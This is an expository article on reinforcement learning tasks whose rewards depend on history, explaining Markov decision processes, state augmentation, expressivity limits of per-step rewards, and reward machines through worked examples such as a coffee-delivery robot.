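# Which reinforcement learning tasks need a history-dependent reward, and how common they are in practice

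## What is a history-dependent reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, it learns to favor actions that bring more reward. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward, and most of the theory assumes that this rule needs only the current situation, the agent's action and the result. Many ordinary goals also depend on earlier events. For example, a waiter who serves a cup of coffee has done well only if someone ordered it earlier.

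Researchers also call a history-dependent reward non-Markovian. The same reward can be history-dependent under one description of the situation but not under another.

### The standard model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the description of the situation on which the reward and the agent's choice may depend. The agent picks an *action* a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, and a policy is memoryless if it uses only the current state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted:

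G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the average return.

A reward that depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′ is a *per-step reward*, called a "Markov reward" in most papers. Some definitions use only the current state, and others use the state and action. The choice affects borderline cases. For example, a reward for raising the score in a video game compares two successive screens, so it is per-step if the definition includes the next state and history-dependent if it includes only the current one.

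The restriction buys a great deal. Write v*(s) for the best average return that any policy can get starting from s. Under a per-step reward it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ v*(s′) ], with the sum running over s′

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can come next, not on how the agent reached it. Many learning algorithms are based on this relationship, called the Bellman equation. It also means that, in a finite MDP with discounting, some memoryless policy does as well as any other policy.

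An *observation* is what the agent sees at a step, which may leave out part of the state. The *history* is the full sequence of observations (or states) and actions up to now. A *history-dependent reward* depends on earlier states or actions that the current state does not contain. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) starts from the general case, in which every new state and every reward may depend on everything that came before. The MDP is a convenient special case of this.

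### The coffee robot

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) opens with a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee if somebody has asked for it and the robot has not yet served that request. Suppose the state includes only whether somebody is asking for coffee now and whether coffee is arriving now. A short episode might go like this, with a reward of 1 for a proper delivery.

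| Step | What happens | State (request now, delivery now) | Reward | Request pending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody asks for coffee | (yes, no) | 0 | yes |
| 2 | Nothing | (no, no) | 0 | yes |
| 3 | The robot delivers | (no, yes) | 1 | no |
| 4 | Nothing | (no, no) | 0 | no |
| 5 | The robot delivers again | (no, yes) | 0 | no |

In both step 3 and step 5, the robot starts from (no, no), takes the action "deliver" and ends in (no, yes). R(s, a, s′) can return only one number for that triple, but the task requires a reward of 1 at step 3 and 0 at step 5, so the reward is history-dependent.

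The last column fixes this with a single bit, p, which records whether a request is pending. The bit becomes 1 when a request comes in, becomes 0 when a delivery goes out and no new request arrives at the same time, and otherwise keeps its value. With p in the state, the delivery at step 3 starts from (no, no, p = 1) and the one at step 5 starts from (no, no, p = 0). These are different states and can have different rewards, so the rule "1 for a delivery that starts with p = 1, otherwise 0" is a per-step reward. Adding p raises the number of possible combinations from four to eight.

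Adding a summary of the past in this way is called *state augmentation*. Gaon and Brafman say it is always possible "except for pathological cases". They also describe how a robot that learns without the extra bit may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of whether anyone has asked for it, depending on how often people want coffee and how large the penalty is for making it.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already used the coffee example in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) to introduce decision processes whose reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. They wrote the conditions for reward in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and restricted it to statements about the past and present. In that logic, the coffee condition is roughly "delivery now, and up to the previous step no delivery since the last request". Their rules for evaluating such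 a formula one step at a time produce the pending bit. "No delivery since the last request" is true now if a request is coming in now, or if there is no delivery now and the statement was true a step ago. The bit is easy to find by hand in this example, but Bacchus and colleagues warn that finding a good augmentation, especially a small one, generally takes considerable cleverness. Their main result is an algorithm that constructs one from the formula.

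### A property of the description

Adding the bit to the state changed only the description, not the office or the coffee, but it also changed whether the reward is history-dependent. Relative to a given state description, a reward is history-dependent if two possible histories end in the same state, action and next state but earn different rewards at that last step. Otherwise, it is per-step. *Reward Machines* (2020) makes the same point in symbols, stating that rewards can be non-Markovian relative to the environment's states S and Markovian relative to pairs from S × U, where U is a set of memory states. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses nearly identical wording, so usage has been stable.

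If an engineer had included "open orders" among the state variables from the start, the task would have been an ordinary MDP, with no history-dependent reward. A statement such as "most household tasks have history-dependent rewards" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the state.

At the extreme, the state can be the entire history. No two different histories then share a state, so every reward that is a function of the history becomes per-step. This is of little practical use. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) first defines reward on whole histories, then points out that the memory and the computation per step would grow without bound. It instead uses a bounded summary that the agent updates as it goes. For an agent playing arcade games, the summary might be the last few screens. This can reduce performance, since the summary may omit something that mattered.

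Treating the whole history as the state also makes learning harder. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should never stop learning. Such an agent's history keeps growing, so it is never in exactly the same situation twice, and an algorithm that estimates a state's value by averaging over visits would get only one visit to each state. Restarting in episodes allows histories to repeat in principle, but with ten possible action-observation pairs per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty. The practical question is therefore how small a summary of the history is enough.

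### Late rewards, changing rules and hidden facts

A reward can arrive late without being history-dependent. A chess program that gets 1 for checkmate and 0 until then may wait a hundred moves for its reward, but the reward is per-step because the final position determines whether there is a mate. (A draw by repetition is different, since the rule refers to earlier positions.) *RUDDER* (2018), which presents a method for learning from delayed rewards, treats MDPs in which the whole accumulated reward arrives at the end of the sequence. It also proves that an optimal redistribution of that reward over the earlier steps generally violates the Markov assumption, so giving the reward earlier in this way generally makes it history-dependent.

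Delaying rewards by a fixed number of steps generally makes them history-dependent relative to the original state. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines an operation that delays every reward by k steps, so the agent receives the reward from step t − k at step t, and any remaining rewards at the end. The delayed reward becomes per-step if the state also includes the queue of rewards still to come.

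History-dependent rewards can also be confused with history-dependent transitions, where the current state and action are not enough to predict the next state. A decision process can be non-Markovian in its reward, its transitions, or both (*Neural Reward Machines*, 2024). In the coffee robot example, only the reward is non-Markovian, since the present state is enough to predict how the robot moves. In another example, a door opens only for an agent that typed the right code a minute ago, and the agent is rewarded for being inside the room. If the state leaves out the code, the transitions depend on the past, but the reward depends only on where the agent is. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) studies environments like this one, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend on the past through a finite internal memory. *Policy Gradient Methods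 for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets both observations and rewards depend on the entire history. Results about history-dependent transitions do not automatically apply to history-dependent rewards, or vice versa.

Some facts are hidden from the agent, such as an opponent's cards in poker. The betting so far gives only evidence about the cards, so the best the player can do is keep a probability for each possible hand. The pending bit is easier to handle because it follows with certainty from what the robot has seen and done. Gaon and Brafman rely on this. Ordinary state variables change by chance, but the variables their method adds change deterministically, so the agent can track them exactly. If somebody orders coffee while the robot is out of earshot, the bit both depends on history and is hidden.

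### Three senses of "requires history"

Papers on non-Markovian goals use one name for problems of very different difficulty. The simplest is the *finite-memory reward*, which depends on something missing from the usual state but small enough to add to it. Coffee is one example. Another, also from Gaon and Brafman, is a reward for serving food only if the person's hands were washed earlier and nothing has dirtied them since. One bit, recording whether the hands are clean, is enough. One bit is also enough to reward a goal only the first time it comes true, an example in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012). Ten independent conditions like these would need ten bits, which would multiply the number of states by up to 1,024, however long the episode is. A common way to represent this memory is a reward machine, a finite-state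 machine that tracks the relevant events and outputs the reward.

Other rewards need a summary of the history that grows with the episode. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then reach the exit by reversing its own path. With four possible directions, a record of n moves takes up to 2n bits. Twenty moves allow about 10¹² different routes, and any memory of fixed size is too small for some longer path.

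Counting needs less memory, but the amount still grows without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the agent must observe the symbol A some number N of times, then B, then C exactly N times. The square marked B doesn't show what N was, so the reward needs a counter, which takes about log₂ N bits. If every episode must stop after H steps, the counter has a maximum value and the memory is finite. Bester and colleagues impose such a limit for learning. The distinction between fixed and growing memory is therefore sharp only for episodes of unlimited length. With a time limit, the practical question is how large the summary gets.

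The third sense is the *policy-level objective*, a goal that no sum of rewards along an episode captures. Suppose a museum wants its night guard to be unpredictable about which of two doors he checks first. His choice on a single night can't show whether he is unpredictable. Scoring each night separately doesn't help either, because a guard who flips a coin gets the average of the two doors' scores, which is never higher than the better door's score. The goal concerns the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) formalises such goals as functions of the policy's occupancy measure, which is roughly how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. It gives visiting the states as evenly as possible as a natural example. According to *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General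 Utilities* (2020), the value function is not even well defined for such general objectives, so the Bellman equation cannot be applied.

Goals about what could have happened also belong here. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. An agent can satisfy this instruction without ever going back. Whether it could have returned depends on the environment's transition probabilities along paths it did not take, and its history does not contain them.

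## Which tasks can no per-step reward express if the state is fixed?

Adding one bit to the state was enough for the coffee robot. Suppose instead that the states, actions and transition probabilities are fixed, and the designer can choose only the reward R(s, a, s′). Some goals are then impossible to express, and how many depends on what counts as a goal.

The usual starting point is the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* credits to the computer scientist Richard Sutton and dates to 2004. In Sutton's wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward. The hypothesis holds for a very wide class of goals if the reward may depend on the whole history, which this wording allows, but it has simple counterexamples when the reward is per-step and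 the state is fixed.

### Three meanings of "task"

Testing the hypothesis requires defining a goal without mentioning reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. The environment is finite with a given discount factor, and the only policies considered are deterministic and memoryless. Alice can describe her task in one of three ways.

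The first is a *set of acceptable policies*, where Alice sorts every policy into good or bad. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) give the example of reaching a goal in fewer than ten steps on average. The second is an *ordering of policies*, where Alice can make finer distinctions, such as great, good and to be avoided, and can leave some pairs unranked. The third is an *ordering of trajectories*, which compares individual runs of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

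A per-step reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same average return from the start state and every other policy has a strictly lower one. Abel and colleagues also use a looser test, which lets the acceptable policies have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. For the two kinds of ordering, the returns must follow the order Alice wants.

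Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases no per-step reward can express. They deliberately left out history-dependent rewards because per-step rewards are standard in the field and rewards on whole histories may be too hard to learn from. Allowing history-dependent rewards would also raise the question of whether to change the state.

### Each action in exactly one state

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. For example, suppose a robot alternates between a hotel's two doors, A and B (the states), and greets guests in English (action 1) or French (action 2). The owner wants a different language at each door and does not care which door gets which.

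There are four memoryless policies. V₁₂ is the average return of the policy that speaks English at door A and French at door B, and V₁₁, V₂₁ and V₂₂ are the average returns of the others. The owner accepts the policies that speak a different language at each door (12 and 21) and rejects those that speak the same language at both (11 and 22).

The greeting has no effect on where the robot goes next, so every policy visits each door equally often. Let d_A and d_B be the discounted number of visits to each door, and let R(A, 1) be the reward for speaking English at door A. Then:

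V₁₂ = d_A R(A, 1) + d_B R(B, 2)

V₂₁ = d_A R(A, 2) + d_B R(B, 1)

V₁₁ = d_A R(A, 1) + d_B R(B, 1)

V₂₂ = d_A R(A, 2) + d_B R(B, 2)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. Suppose some reward makes both wanted policies optimal, each with return V*. The two unwanted returns then also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed the maximum V*, so both equal V*, and the unwanted policies are optimal too. No reward passes the looser test either, because if each wanted policy had a higher return than each unwanted one, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand sum.

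The equation assumes that transitions ignore the action, but Abel and colleagues show that the task is inexpressible for every transition function and every discount factor. A per-step reward gives each state its own set of best actions, and a policy is optimal if it picks from that set in every state it visits. If both languages are best at door A and both are best at door B, every combination is optimal. A per-step reward cannot make the best choice in one state depend on what the agent chose in another.

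The coffee robot fails for the same reason. In the state (no, no), where nobody is asking and no coffee is arriving, it should sometimes deliver and sometimes do nothing. But a reward that makes both actions optimal in that state also makes it optimal to always deliver or never deliver there.

### Always move in the same direction

Another of their examples is a grid where the state is the agent's position (x, y) and the task is to keep moving in the same direction. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and a reward makes all four policies optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell, so a policy that zigzags across the grid is optimal too.

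A per-step reward can keep the agent on a straight line if it always starts from the same cell in the middle of a grid and its moves never fail, because its position then shows which way it has been going. The reward would be −1 for any move that does not continue in a straight line away from the starting cell, with no penalty for the first move. The task still fails the strict test of Abel and colleagues, but only because of policies that differ from the acceptable ones in cells the agent never visits.

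Adding the previous move to the state repairs the general case. Let the reward be 1 when the agent repeats its previous move and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. An agent that never turns gets

0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9 for γ = 0.9, whatever direction it chose. An agent that turns at step k loses γᵏ and has no way to earn it back. The best runs are exactly the straight ones. The previous move has five possible values (four directions, plus "none" at the start), so the number of states grows at most fivefold.

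A reward of 1 for switching languages also expresses the hotel robot's task once the state includes the previous greeting.

### Testing a task with a linear program

For a small environment, a computer can decide whether a suitable per-step reward exists. Let d_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, on average. Its return is

V_π = Σ d_π(s, a) R(s, a), with the sum running over all states and actions.

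The environment and the policy determine d_π, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards. "These two policies have equal returns" is then a linear equation, and "this policy beats that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues for sets of acceptable policies has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
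2. Compute d_π for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns and to beat every fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need some upper and lower limit, or multiplying them all by a constant would raise ε forever.)

If the largest ε is positive, the program returns the rewards that achieve it. Otherwise no per-step reward expresses the task.

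Checking the fringe is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. If the task is expressible, that optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must pass through the fringe. An unacceptable policy outside the fringe therefore does no better than some policy in it. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbors that differ from it in one state.

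In the hotel example, the fringe is 11 and 22. The constraints require V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₂₁. Adding them gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. Since V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, ε cannot be positive.

The method takes polynomial time, and similar programs handle the two kinds of ordering. The method requires rewards that can take any value. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known for it.

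Abel and colleagues also tested a designed reward in a 4×3 grid world with a goal cell and a fire cell, where moves sometimes slip sideways. Their set of acceptable policies contained two very cautious ones, in which the agent steps at right angles to the fire and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behavior with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The faster learning is unsurprising because the designed reward already contained a lot of information about which policies were acceptable.

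The programs can also search for one reward that works in several environments at once. Such a reward may not exist even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The proof uses two environments with the same states and actions, but the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other, and the reward can depend only on the state. In that example, a reward that also depends on the action works, since it can be higher for the right action in each state. The paper conjectures that similar cases exist for these richer rewards, but does not prove it.

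### How often do random tasks fail?

Abel and colleagues used this test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are in small environments. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each one. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from each other.

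In nearly all cases, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more dissimilar and as their number grew. More tasks passed the looser test than the strict one. The paper takes these results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases, but warns that the trends probably depend on the environments chosen.

Counting pairs of policies suggests why random tasks fail so often. The 81 policies form 3,240 pairs. Suppose the agent can reach every state under every policy. If two policies differ in two or more states and both are optimal, then any policy that follows one in some states and the other in the rest is also optimal, so the pair fails. Only the 324 pairs (10%) that differ in exactly one state pass the strict test.

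Drawing tasks at random therefore mostly produces instructions like "do exactly this in all four states, or exactly that, but nothing in between". People rarely want this. Someone who wants a robot to reach a flag, for example, will usually accept any route that gets there in time. Engineers also choose the state variables with the task in mind, while the experiment fixes the states first and draws the task afterwards. The results describe the space of all conceivable tasks, but they are not an estimate of how many tasks in practice need a history-dependent reward.

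### Five conditions on preferences

The counterexamples leave open which goals a per-step reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact answer by treating a goal as a set of preferences over histories, not policies. Here, a history is a sequence of transitions, each pairing an observation with the action that follows it. The designer compares histories and lotteries over histories, such as a coin flip between two.

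Four of their five conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third option C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
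- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history. The designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility.

This is already enough for a history-dependent reward. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, and let the reward be the change in utility:

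r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards over an episode is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. For the coffee robot, u can be the number of proper deliveries so far, so r is 1 exactly when the robot completes one. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward defined this way generally requires complete memory of the history.

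The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, rules out this dependence on the past. Here the transition t comes first, and t·A means t followed by A. In terms of utilities, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

for every transition t and every A and B. The number γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but not on A or B. In words, something that happens first may shrink the difference between two possible futures, but it may not reverse that difference or create one where there was none. Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between two lotteries, so it does not presuppose utilities. When γ(t) = 1, the designer faces a coin flip between A and B and does not care which of the two has t put in front of it.

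Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a per-step reward r and a discount γ(t) such that average utility ranks the lotteries correctly and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Most of the proof is short. If the utility of the empty history is set to 0, r(t) is defined as the utility of t alone, and B in the fifth condition is the empty history, the formula follows immediately. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, which is the fifth condition rearranged. Bowling and colleagues also provide a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

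The discount in this theorem may change from one transition to the next. The return defined earlier uses the same γ at every step, so it can express fewer preferences than the theorem allows.

Coffee delivery violates the fifth condition. Let t be a step in which somebody asks for coffee and the robot waits. Let A be a step in which nobody is asking and the robot delivers, and let B be the same step with the robot idle. Let u count the deliveries that answer a request. After the request, delivering beats idling by u(t·A) − u(t·B) = 1. Without a request, the difference is u(A) − u(B) = 0. The condition would require 1 = γ(t) × 0, which no value of γ(t) satisfies. If the observation includes the pending bit p, the delivery after the request is a different transition because it starts with p = 1. That transition beats idling by 1 wherever it appears, so γ(t) = 1 satisfies the condition.

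The hotel robot also violates it. If the robot uses English at door A, French is better than English at door B, but if it uses French at door A, English is better at door B. Since γ(t) cannot be negative, the first preference requires u(French at B) to be higher than u(English at B), and the second requires the opposite.

Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in the action it would take in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start because they judge policies only by the histories they produce. This seems reasonable, since the two policies never behave differently.

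Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a closely related result with a condition that is easier to check intuitively. Their *memorylessness* axiom requires that the designer's preference between two futures starting from the same state not depend on how that state was reached. Coffee delivery violates this axiom. Preferences that satisfy it along with the four standard axioms have a utility of the form r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, even above 1. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, forces every multiplier to equal 1, which makes the utility a plain sum of rewards.

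The strictest of their axioms covers goals where only the final state matters, as in chess but not figure skating. The utility of a run is then the score of its last state minus the score of its first. The reward for each step is the change in this score, so a per-step reward can always express these goals.

The other axioms also exclude some goals. A goal that limits a second quantity, such as energy use, can violate independence or continuity. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness because some people think values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. Anyone who writes a per-step reward implicitly accepts all five conditions.

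### Is a task a best policy or a full ranking?

A per-step reward can make any deterministic, memoryless policy π* optimal by giving the agent +1 whenever it does what π* would do and −1 otherwise. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the reward hypothesis is therefore true if a goal is just a desired policy of this kind. This gives an easy reply to the counterexamples. The hotel owner could choose English at A and French at B and reward that, and somebody who wants an agent to keep moving in one direction could reward it for going left. Both would get acceptable behavior without any extra memory.

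This does not work for the coffee robot. Its owner wants it to act differently in the same state depending on whether a request is pending, which no memoryless policy on the original state can do. A per-step reward can favor "always deliver" or "never deliver", but the owner wants neither. This kind of failure seems more important for deciding which tasks really need history, because in the hotel and grid examples a per-step reward fails only if the designer insists that several policies be tied for best.

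The reason to specify more than the best policy is that agents often fall short of it. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that should reach a goal as fast as possible. The optimal policy alone doesn't determine whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still forever, and most designers would have a preference. The hotel example has the same problem. With γ = 0.9 and a start at door A, the +1/−1 reward gives English-then-French a return of 10. The reverse assignment, which the owner likes equally well, is penalized at every step and gets −10, the lowest possible return. English at both doors gets about 0.5 and French at both about −0.5.

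The +1/−1 reward also requires the designer to know the right action in every state in advance, so there is little left to learn. Bowling and colleagues make a similar objection to defining goals as policies. If the goal already specifies the behavior, the agent only has to carry it out or rewrite it in another form, and they think intelligence must involve more than that. Preferences over histories describe what should happen, and the agent has to work out how to bring it about.

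In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the disagreement with a distinction from linguistics, treating the reward function as the form of a goal and the preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. Abel and Ho slightly overstate the 2021 result when they say informally that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of policies. An environment with only one state has no such set, because the agent has only one choice to make.

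On this view, the right form depends on what the designer needs to say and how easily an agent can compute with it. Abel and Ho list temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, as more expressive than per-step reward but still compatible with dynamic programming (methods based on the Bellman equation). They leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Starting from rewards makes computation easy but limits which goals the theory can describe. Preferences remove that limit, but someone must then specify how long a goal's description may be and how hard it is to compute with.

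## How much memory turns a history-dependent reward into a per-step one?

One extra bit of memory was enough for the coffee robot, and remembering the previous greeting was enough for the hotel robot. Both solutions were easy to spot because the tasks were tiny. For larger tasks, there are systematic ways to find what memory is needed and how large it has to be.

### From a formula to a larger state

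Bacchus and colleagues called an MDP with a history-dependent reward a *decision process with non-Markovian rewards*, or NMRDP. A table can't list the reward for every history because there are infinitely many, so they assign a number to each of a few temporal-logic formulas. At each step, the agent earns the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true then.

Small changes to a formula can reward different behavior. If G is the goal, "G now" rewards the agent at every step where G holds, so the agent gains by keeping G true. "G now, and never before" rewards it only the first time G holds. "G now, and command C within the last k steps" rewards it for answering a command before a deadline. Using three such formulas together, with deadlines of one, two and three steps, gives the most reward for an answer after one step, because all three are then true.

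To turn this into an ordinary MDP, their algorithm labels each original state with the relevant part of the past. The label must determine which reward formulas are true now and, together with the next state, determine the next label. The original transition probabilities stay the same. Any policy for the larger MDP therefore earns the same return as the corresponding history-dependent policy in the original problem, and standard algorithms can find the best one.

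In their worked example, the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. P and Q are the only state variables, so there are four original states. In the two states where Q is false, the label only has to record whether P was true one step ago, in case Q becomes true next, so each state needs two labels. In the two states where Q is true, the label must also record whether P was true two steps ago, so each state needs four labels. The total is 4 + 8 = 12 states.

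That count applies when the reward depends only on the state the agent has just reached. If the reward can depend on the whole step from s to s′, as in the definition used here, eight states are enough, because the label of s shows whether P was true one step before s, which is two steps before s′.

For the condition "P was true n steps ago", the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, so each state can have 2ⁿ labels. Bacchus and colleagues show that the number of labels per state is at most 2 to the power of the formulas' total length. They judge the method practical because the number is generally large only when the task requires a lot of history.

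*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) explains why such states are hard to build by hand. In one example, a care robot should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, visit all the rooms on a ward in a given order, and answer each request in time. Its state needs a timer, its position in the list of rooms and a record of open requests. The reward is still history-dependent if the designer leaves out something relevant, but including too much slows down the many solution methods that work through every state.

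The smallest sufficient memory also depends on the environment. Thiébaux and colleagues use the same reward (Q now, P two steps ago) in a small world where, if P becomes true while Q is still false, no action can make Q true. After that, the agent can't earn any reward, so its history no longer matters. A simple translation gives eight states, while one that drops useless distinctions gives six. The computation needed to find those distinctions can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

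The logic used in 1996 also cannot express some simple patterns, such as "P has been true at every step, and the number of steps is even", although three memory values (even so far, odd so far, failed) are enough to track this one. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) closes this gap with a logic that can express everything a regular expression can. One of its formulas requires a robot to get permission before each entry to a restricted area. In the worst case, the memory for a formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but Brafman and colleagues say it is manageable in most cases.

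### Building a reward machine

A designer can also skip the logic and draw the memory directly as a reward machine. In *Reward Machines*, the definition has these parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the task and may be empty;
- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which returns the events that happened in a step, such as "reached A";
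- a transition function δᵤ(u, events), which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, events), which gives the reward.

This is the simple version. In the general version, each machine state selects a full per-step reward R(s, a, s′), so the reward can include penalties for things like motor effort. An ordinary per-step reward is a machine with one state.

For example, the machine for the task "collect A, then B, never C" needs four states. In the start state u₀, the agent does not have A yet, and in u₁ it does. The other two states, "done" and "failed", are terminal. Each cell below gives the next machine state and the reward.

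| Machine state | A | B | C | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (A not collected) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | failed, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (A collected) | u₁, 0 | done, 1 | failed, 0 | u₁, 0 |

The agent starts in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid. A is in the top right corner, B is directly below the start, and C is in the center. The *product* of the grid and the machine is an MDP whose states are pairs (cell, machine state). When the agent moves, the grid determines the next cell, and the machine then updates its state based on the event in that cell.

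There are 9 × 4 = 36 pairs, but the agent can reach only 16. In u₀ it can be in any of the seven cells other than A and C, because entering either one changes the machine state. In u₁ it can be in any of the seven cells other than B and C. The last two pairs are "done" at B and "failed" at C.

The shortest successful route is right, right, left, left, down. It crosses the top middle cell twice, going right the first time and left the second. A policy based only on the cell can't do this, but one based on both the cell and the machine state can, because the machine state is u₀ on the way out and u₁ on the way back.

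### How fast the memory grows

Suppose the agent must collect n items in any order and then deliver them. The machine has to record which items the agent has, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so with twenty items it needs more than a million states before delivery. No smaller machine works, because any two different sets need different states. Some item i is in one set and missing from the other. If the agent now collects everything except i and delivers, it should earn the reward only if it already had i.

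If the order is fixed, the machine only has to track how far along the list the agent is, so n items need n + 1 states before delivery. Tasks with several separate sequences need an intermediate number of states. In one task from *Reward Machines*, the agent must touch a red ball then a green one, a blue one then a cyan one, and a magenta one then a yellow one, but it can interleave the three pairs in any way. Each pair has three stages, so there are 3³ = 27 combinations.

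The next table compares common kinds of memory in an episode of 100 steps with four possible actions.

| What the reward depends on | Memory | Number of possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A has happened | One bit | 2 |
| How many times A has happened | A counter | 101 |
| Total cost so far, if each step costs a whole number from 0 to 9 | A running total | 901 |
| The last three actions | A short list | 64 |
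| Every action so far | The full list | About 10⁶⁰ |

These numbers matter most for algorithms that store a separate value for each state. A neural network can take a counter or a running total as one extra input and treat 41 and 42 as nearly the same. Ten yes/no conditions add ten inputs, although the network still has to learn how they combine. Some goals about risk need a running total of the reward itself.

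### One extra number per objective

A reward can depend on history even when every part of it is per-step. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, slightly more than playing twice and then working forever (3.18).

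The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, it gets the same answer and plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of these plans. Because there is only one state, no memoryless, deterministic policy can play once and then work.

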